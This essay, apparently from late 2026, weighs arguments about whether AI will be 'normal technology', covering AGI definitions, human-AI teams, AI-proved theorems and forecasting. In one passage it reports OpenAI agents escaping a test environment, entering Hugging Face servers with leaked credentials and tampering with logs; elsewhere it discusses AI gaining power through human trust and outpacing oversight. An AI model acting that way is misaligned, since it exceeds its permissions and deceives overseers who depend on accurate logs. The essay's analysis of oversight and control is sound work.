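In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The example counts against Patel's loose definition but not against Legg and Hutter's formula, in which every agent starts each environment from the same position, so Stalin would not have the Soviet state behind him in most of them.

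Patel goes on to argue that power in the real world comes mainly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate. Physicists do not run the world, and Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Patel also thinks that AI companies are training systems for specific valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks is only weakly connected with power.

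This supports the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy, because people can withhold their consent if power depends on it. But Patel's historical example is less reassuring. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while the abilities of many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel expects AI to follow the same pattern, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI outwitting humanity.

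Groups of AI systems may have advantages over groups of people. One reader replied to Patel that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned, and that AI systems can communicate more easily with each other than with people. Another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The fact that the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent shows only that power requires other things besides intelligence, such as ambition and luck. Oliviahelens adds that powerful people hire physicists, and that an AI system could hire people too.

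The third premise has a similar problem. Technology explains why modern humans are more powerful than ancestors with much the same brains, but not why humans developed that technology and gorillas did not. Any explanation of that has to include differences between their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor compare modern humans with earlier humans, which makes AI look like the latest tool, while Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, which makes AI look like a new maker of tools. Both comparisons are accurate, but which one fits AI depends on how far AI systems, which can already use tools, come to invent and use technology independently.

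Patel's account of power also fits *AI 2027* better than it may seem to. In that story, Agent-5 is so capable that officials learn to trust its advice, and it gains authority largely through that trust, without needing force. Real organisations promote people in much the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly rely on this process themselves. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. That should stop a system that keeps making mistakes, but a system that performs well at every stage is given more access, so the safeguard itself can turn capability into power. They answer that organisations can grant access in small pieces. In computer security, the principle of least privilege already limits each user or program to what it needs for its task. They expect companies to keep such controls because poorly controlled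 AI will make too many errors to be good business. This commercial reason weakens as AI makes fewer errors, and by then a company that still restricts its AI may bear costs that its competitors avoid.

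## Whether "superintelligence" and "AGI" are useful terms

A term's usefulness does not depend only on its precision. Doctors call some elderly patients frail without agreeing on where frailty begins, and the word still helps them decide who should have an operation. Body mass index is precise, yet it classes many muscular athletes as overweight. So even if "superintelligence" is merely vague and not incoherent, people might think more clearly without it. The same could be true of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) defines it as a hypothetical stage at which AI can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities across any task, and notes that researchers do not agree on what would qualify.

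Narayanan and Kapoor think both terms encourage bad reasoning. People who use them tend to assume, without saying so, that a very capable system will also be a powerful one. They also tend to imagine a threshold beyond which AI will have large effects, and so pay more attention to what laboratories build than to how everyone else uses it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a similar complaint in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say the genre of books and essays predicting what AGI will do to society is more likely to mislead smart people than to guide public action.

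### "AGI is not a milestone"

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. Some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, and sceptics replied, as usual, that nobody agrees on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply missed the point. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they suggested that if AGI is such a momentous achievement, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

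Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and it helped to end a war quickly. They expect AGI to have neither property. They imagine a future system with the same design as o3 but far more competent, which always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. It would be superhuman at chess, since it could download a chess program. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, and its developer would have strong commercial reasons to call it AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless the developer retrained it, and they expect it would fail badly at many real tasks.

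The example counts against loose definitions of AGI, but someone who thinks AGI must be able to learn on the job can reply that the imagined system isn't AGI, so its failures don't show what AGI would do.

Most of the essay is about the consequences people expect from AGI, such as sudden mass unemployment. In response to that prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slow pace of diffusion and point out that what counts as "economically valuable work" changes. As people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, a definition of AGI based on such work gets harder to meet. They are also unsure that AGI would bring much faster long-run growth, because the slowest sector holds back the rest. If steam power had been enough for an industrial revolution, they write, the Roman Empire would have had one.

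Some people also expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the world. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so no country can keep the methods secret for long. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They argue that if the benefits take decades to spread, a lead of some months hardly matters, and a country gains more from cloud computing and a trained workforce. This argument depends on the benefits being economic. The essay leaves out military AI, and a lead of a few months in finding security flaws could matter immediately.

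In discussing loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor examine a definition of "powerful AI", the term preferred by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei first lists abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, and then actions, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. The actions depend partly on permission, because a laboratory decides whether a model may order materials. Predicting "powerful AI" in this sense therefore means predicting both a technical advance and a series of human decisions. This distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because companies now routinely let agents act on the internet.

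Narayanan and Kapoor also separate AGI from recursive self-improvement. They say either could arrive long before the other, so a declaration of AGI would be a poor warning of an intelligence explosion. They concede that self-improvement could cause some abrupt effects and want early warning systems for it. This is a large concession because it means AI development may contain at least one milestone worth watching for, even if that milestone isn't called AGI.

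Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a declaration of AGI is "not actionable", meaning that it should not change what businesses, governments or safety researchers do. For years, however, such a declaration could have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. *Why there is no AGI*, by the newsletter writer natlikethat, recounts that a 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to the technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the two companies, with a great deal of money at stake, replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, evidently preferring a date to a declaration of AGI.

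### Would anyone know?

The writer Jasmine Sun asks in her jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)* whether people will know AGI when they see it. She has collected more than 20 definitions of AGI and related ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor sort such definitions by what each refers to and find a fatal flaw in each group.

| What the definition refers to | Example | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | OpenAI in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | The result depends on what people allow AI to do, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory |
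| Inner workings | AI that understands causes, plans and learns as people do | Nobody can observe this reliably, and AI could transform society without it |
| Behaviour in tests | AI that matches people on exam questions | Developers can raise the scores without making AI more useful |

They illustrate the first objection with medical research. Societies will not let AI run large experiments on patients by itself, so AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher, however capable it is. They call it a category error to test a system in isolation and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

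That goes too far, because an AI system could be able to do a job that nobody lets it do, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no simulation can reproduce the mess of a real workplace well enough to settle whether a system is AGI. This argument is stronger, but it concerns how to identify AGI and doesn't change what the term means.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. By September 2025, they doubted even that, and wrote that people won't necessarily know "even post facto". Electricity clearly transformed factories, but no particular generator marks when that happened. Similarly, if AI has taken over most of today's office work by 2060, historians may find hundreds of models, products and changes in the law, but no single system they can identify as the first AGI.

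The claim that nobody will recognise AGI is plausible if the change is gradual. If a single system took over half of all office work within two years, historians could easily date the change. The claim therefore follows from the prediction of slow diffusion and adds no evidence for it.

### How a good forecast question loses its meaning

Forecasters need questions whose answers nobody will dispute. "Will AI become as intelligent as people?" fails this requirement, because two honest judges could disagree about the same system. The Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" avoids this problem by counting only exam performance.

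That was a reasonable choice, but the title still contains "intelligence". A reader who sees only the title and the 95% forecast will think it is about something much larger. Narayanan and Kapoor call the definition too watered down to reveal much about AI's effects.

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, has also lost most of its importance. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers expected any system that passed to be humanlike in important respects and able to automate many kinds of work. Language models can arguably pass the test, and they compare the experience to climbing a mountain and finding that the peak was a false summit. People who then set a harder test have learned something about the old one, even if they seem to be moving the goalposts.

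Older tests of AGI also overlooked some abilities. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test" requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Software without a body fails it even if it can prove theorems no mathematician could prove.

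A question can be both easy to settle and informative. The Remote Labor Index produces a definite score from real freelance projects, and an employer would learn far more from a forecast of that score than from a forecast of exam results. This suggests that the problem with the Metaculus question was its choice of test, and that better definitions are worth looking for.

### Definitions from people who use the word

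Two founders of DeepMind still find "AGI" useful, and each gives it a more specific meaning. Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, uses "Minimal AGI" for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. In November 2026 he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar by requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he expected such a system within two to three years.

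Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Unlike an exam, this would test whether AI can find a new idea. The test would be hard to carry out because developers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data, and too little writing from before 1911 may survive to train a capable model. A system that passed might also still be unable to run a hospital ward.

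Most adults would meet Legg's standard for AGI, but almost no human could pass Hassabis's test, so a system could meet the first and fall far short of the second. Although the two give similar dates for AGI, they are forecasting different things. Anyone who hears "AGI by 2028" should ask which kind the speaker means. When that is clear, the term is useful for setting research goals. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Sun reached a similar conclusion, that AGI is better understood as an aspiration of AI researchers than as a technical milestone.

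The case for keeping "superintelligence" is more practical. Anyone who plans for AI systems beyond human oversight needs a name for them. "AI" is too broad because it includes spam filters, and model names go out of date within months. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word this way when he urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

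"Superintelligence" is a poor term for planners because it describes how well a system performs, while they worry about whether anyone can check what it does. Some superhuman work is easy to oversee, such as a proof that no mathematician could have found but a computer can verify. In *AI 2027*, people fall behind in checking Agent-3, which is well short of superintelligence, because it works too fast. Planners do need a term, but they could name the problem directly, for example as AI whose work people can no longer check.

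Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates agents, into a system that warns people when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. Several thresholds would be more informative than one but harder to use in a law, since legislators may want a single rule for the most dangerous systems.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

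In September 2026 the US government gave "superintelligence" an official meaning that has little to do with either camp. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported on 22 September that he wanted the term in official documents. A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out that the phrase was already a term of art.

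The executive order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, such as a spam filter. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts stay as they are, but warns that federal documents may start to diverge from state laws and industry standards. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

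Other politicians used the word in its older sense. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two leading progressives in Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. If a court applied the definition in Trump's order to their ban, the ban would outlaw spam filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would reserve the term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump, but Giella found both terms in use, sometimes on the same page.

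Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, thinks the terminology was a problem long before Trump. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding request, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Minsky later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack many unrelated mental processes into it. Sinha argues that such language makes people judge software as if it were a mind, misdirects public concern and derails regulation.

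Sinha's own example shows that vagueness alone doesn't make a term useless. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that "privacy" has no single definition and covers a cluster of related protections. Lawyers still find the term useful. She argues more convincingly that a metaphor can supply a false explanation. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it invents a court case implies that it normally perceives the truth, but it produces true and false sentences by the same process.

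But a word can be misused and still refer to something real. Trump's order has no bearing on whether AI will one day outperform people in virtually every domain. Sinha also objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports about OpenAI agents that reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her own description is plainer but would alarm a security team just as much. She says the agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked credentials to enter the servers and tampered with the logs.

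## Humans with tools as the baseline for superhuman AI

Anyone who calls an AI system superhuman is comparing it with people, and the verdict depends on what those people may use. There are three possible comparisons:

1. AI against an unaided person, who has only what is in their head.
2. AI against a person with ordinary tools, such as a notebook, a spreadsheet or a search engine.
3. AI alone against a person working with the same AI.

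A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers better than nearly everyone who works in their head, and faster than anyone with pencil and paper, but it can only tie with someone using an identical calculator. It is therefore superhuman only when compared with people who don't have a calculator.

People who warn about superintelligence usually compare AI with humans working without tools. Bostrom's definition refers to human cognitive performance and doesn't mention tools. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use tools, including AI itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple automated tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

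Much of the optimism in "AI as Normal Technology" rests on the claim that AI will never be much more capable than people who have AI. If so, the paper argues, controlling AI becomes far easier, because nobody has to contain a vastly superior mind.

### Why count the tools?

The essay argues for counting tools as part of human ability on the premise that technology, not biology, has made people more powerful. Measuring how good humans are at astronomy without their telescopes, for example, would be odd. Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own. The computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart thought about computers in a similar way in the early 1960s.

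In the AI Futures Project reply, Scott Alexander uses the same fact to argue against the idea that people are already near the limit. He writes that nobody can be sure whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but that McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them.

Both sides therefore accept that tools matter, but they disagree about how to describe the result when the tool performs most of the task. An astronomer decides where to point the telescope and interprets the image, but an AI system can increasingly do both. Alexander asks whether a human standing on top of a train is, in some sense, larger than either the train or the human alone. The combination may be larger, but nearly all of its size comes from the train.

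The essay also argues that the main limit on human ability is speed, and that speed seldom matters. Few jobs require long calculations at high speed or very fast reactions. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss two that do, chess and the control of nuclear reactors.

### Chess and nuclear reactors

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, people could still improve on the machines' play. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that let players use any help they liked. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers because they steered their programs so well. Chess programs have since improved so much that a player who overrules one usually makes a worse move. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the AI. A player with a program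 can still match the program alone, but only by copying its moves.

Nuclear reactors are a better example for the thesis. If a sensor reading crosses a limit, an automatic system drives control rods into the core within seconds. People decide when to start the reactor, how much power it should produce and where to set the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that when a task requires superhuman speed, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

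This works because engineers can write the fast part as a simple rule and test it thoroughly in advance. It is harder when the fast part requires judgement. A company under attack from AI agents may have to decide within seconds which of its own systems to shut down, and the right choice depends on what the attackers are trying to do. If the company lets an AI system decide, people keep overall control only in the sense that they chose the system and can switch it off later.

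### A claim that cannot fail

The third comparison rules out superintelligence partly by definition. A person working with an AI system can always copy its answer, so the best possible team never scores lower than the AI alone. This would be true even if the AI understood everything and the person understood nothing, so it is no evidence that people could control the AI.

Real teams are different, because people sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose that an AI system answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The person working with it corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. The team's score is then

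*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

The table shows what happens as the AI improves if a person corrects half of its mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers. The figures are illustrative.

| AI alone, correct out of 1,000 | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 35 | 815 |
| 900 | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 980 | 10 | 49 | 941 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. They help a great deal at first, but as the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes for them to correct and more right answers for them to spoil. They stop being useful when *a* reaches *c*/(*c* + *s*), here about 91%. Beyond that point, the team does better if the person intervenes less, and someone who never intervenes is only approving the AI's answers.

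This suggests testing whether the person improves the AI's result or only approves it, a test the thesis could fail. Researchers can give the same tasks to the AI alone and to people working with it, and compare the scores. If the scores are equal, the person may still be useful as a safeguard, but only if they would reject bad answers, which requires a separate check. Airport security offices project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage to see whether the staff notice. An employer could similarly mix deliberate errors into an AI system's output and count how many the supervisor rejects.

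Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, either the approval will become a formality or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer lighter forms of oversight, in which people intervene only when something looks wrong, though those people still have to recognise a bad answer.

### Trials of human–AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

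The average combines two opposite results. Compared with the better of the two working alone, teams scored 0.46 standard deviations higher when the people were better than the AI and 0.54 lower when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the teams 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the teams 69%. Someone who knows birds also knows when to distrust the AI's answer, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for overruling it.

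In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

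Their next trial, published in 2025, had a better outcome for doctors working with GPT-4. It gave 92 doctors cases that required treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, so the trial can't establish whether the doctors added anything.

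People without medical training did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a patient and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion among several.

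These trials favour the AI working alone in one respect, because it received a complete written case. Somebody had already examined the patient, decided which details mattered and written them down. A sick person at home has to do this themselves. Like the top layer of the software sandwich, this work consists of deciding what the problem is. The lack of a written case explains only part of the British participants' failures, because the models' replies included a relevant condition in most conversations and many people still didn't pick it out.

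All of these trials also used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be applied to the AI of late 2026. By the arithmetic above, better models should leave even less for people to correct, unless people have become better at judging when to intervene.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for the thesis. It doesn't require fast reactions, and generations of talented people had already tried to solve its famous problems with every tool they had. Between September and November 2026, AI solved several of them, some with an expert's guidance and others with almost no human help.

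By the first two comparisons, AI is superhuman at solving many open problems. The third comparison depends on what people contributed, which varied a great deal. They contributed least to the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of these results came from a single prompt. In those cases, a person chose the problem and the AI did the mathematics.

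The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all the important zeros of a certain function (the points where its value is zero) lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of these zeros that lie on the line.

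TechSpot reported that the staff's input to that result was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work, and a third employee worked with Claude to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Although no person supplied a new idea, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed one and that the proof seemed to contain one.

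The full proof followed in November, and a person contributed more to it than to the August result. Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had examined that earlier result, described the work in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed repeating a construction √*X* times, where *X* is the length of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

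Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Alpöge probably passes the test, since he improved the result rather than merely approving it. However, the evidence is one person's account, and nobody ran the same model for as many weeks without him. The thesis also needs people to keep contributing as AI improves, but in this one project the human contribution shrank as the AI improved.

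The size of the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, is a problem for the essay's claim about speed. Alpöge didn't publish a readable version because the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. His timeline of the discovery covers six weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor think of speed as quick reactions and rapid calculation, which few jobs need. But the length of a working life also limits how much a person can read, combine and try out, and that affects almost every field of research.

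People had a smaller role in approving the proof than they would have had a few years earlier. The day after the announcement, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. Programs did most of the checking. They checked each step, compared the statement with Mathlib's, looked for definitions altered to make it trivial, and ruled out a bug in Lean. People ran the programs and vouched for the results.

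A second attempt on the same day is better evidence for the value of tools. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote in an update that readers using AI models had told him of problems in the proof. Readers without AI might have taken far longer to find them, although it is unknown how much the readers added to the AI's own checking.

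Humans contributed almost nothing to the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which came three days later. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula combines about 2.4 quintillion products. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has none if the only operations are addition and multiplication.

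An internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced 73,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof shares some ideas with Claude's but differs at key points. When that report came out, people had not improved Claude's argument, and no mathematician had checked the whole proof.

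### What is left for mathematicians

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison suggests that teams like Alpöge and Claude could have a real but temporary advantage over the machine alone, as the amateurs who won in 2005 did.

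Many mathematicians reply that proofs were never the goal. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that proofs were a proxy for human understanding, which AI can now bypass. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he wants the profession to reward "motivated explanations" much as it has rewarded new proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three new results by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about fluids that three mathematicians wrote with heavy AI assistance comes first, because people can read it. The Riemann proof comes last, though Tao notes that it at least has a human author who can help explain it.

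Explanation is valuable, but it comes after the result and doesn't make the proof more correct. It also isn't obviously safe from automation, since Claude wrote the VP ≠ VNP paper itself.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to AI. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship combines several roles, including having the idea, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake. He thinks a language model cannot fill all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect companies to want a person who answers for the work. But someone who signs for a proof they have not read accepts the blame while exercising very little control.

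Mathematicians can work this way because the proof checker Lean catches errors they would miss, and because nobody is harmed while they take years to understand a proof. A health minister who receives an AI-written plan for reorganising hospitals has no such program to check it. If the minister cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, giving them the same AI does not put them in control of it.

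## Forecasting and persuasion as test cases

Forecasting is a good test of how far AI can surpass people because anyone can check whether a forecast came true. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as one of two test cases in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

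Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are about trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools. The simplicity of the tools matters because a team that could consult the rival AI could copy its forecasts and never lose. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 70% likely, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

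### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor base both predictions on what they call irreducible error, the error that even the best possible performer would make because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already close to this limit.

The usual measure of a forecaster's error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

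Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.7 and nobody can find out anything more about it. A forecaster who says 0.7 will be off by 0.3 if it happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.8 can expect 0.22. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

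The second term disappears when the forecast is exactly right. The first term, here 0.21, is the irreducible error.

Now suppose a good opinion poll splits such events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.45. The average probability is still 0.7, but a forecaster who has read the poll can expect a score of 0.0475 in the first group and 0.2475 in the second. The poll therefore lowers the overall floor by more than a quarter, to about 0.15.

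In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to evaluate AI forecasters. In this example they are:

- Uncertainty, the 0.21 that someone would score who knew only how often such events happen.
- Reliability, the penalty for poor calibration, which costs the forecaster who says 0.8 an extra 0.01.
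- Resolution, the 0.0625 that the poll saves by separating likely events from unlikely ones.

The score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. If AI beat people only on reliability, Narayanan and Kapoor could say it had corrected a minor human weakness. They would find a large advantage in resolution much harder to dismiss, because the AI would be distinguishing between events that look equally likely to trained people.

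### Where is the human limit?

In the AI Futures Project reply, Scott Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since people are more plausibly near the limit of what is possible there than in generating energy. But he thinks the field's short history is evidence against putting that limit at the current human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who outperformed the previous best. Around 2015, Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010 and at unassisted teams of superforecasters in 2020.

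Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the limit on forecasting accuracy was fixed. Better polling lowers the irreducible error, and better training, some of it perhaps the product of AI research, helps people use the data. They think forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so trained experts with simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the evidence. In chess, by contrast, enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage.

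That may be true of the evidence a team already has, but finding more takes time. A forecaster who finds the poll can expect 0.15, while one who misses it can expect 0.21, even if both reason perfectly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says AI's main advantage is in finding evidence. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now says AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

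Speed can matter in forecasting, although it matters less when a government can give a team several weeks for one important question. De Neufville still sees weaknesses in the AI systems, which sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters make.

Nobody can observe the irreducible error directly. If the best human team scores 0.15, the irreducible error might be 0.14 or 0.05, and the only way to find out is for someone to score lower. A clear win for AI would therefore refute the prediction, but a tie could mean either that both have reached the irreducible error or that AI has just matched humans and will keep improving.

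### AI against the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in 2025, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. The institute later put the gap at 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

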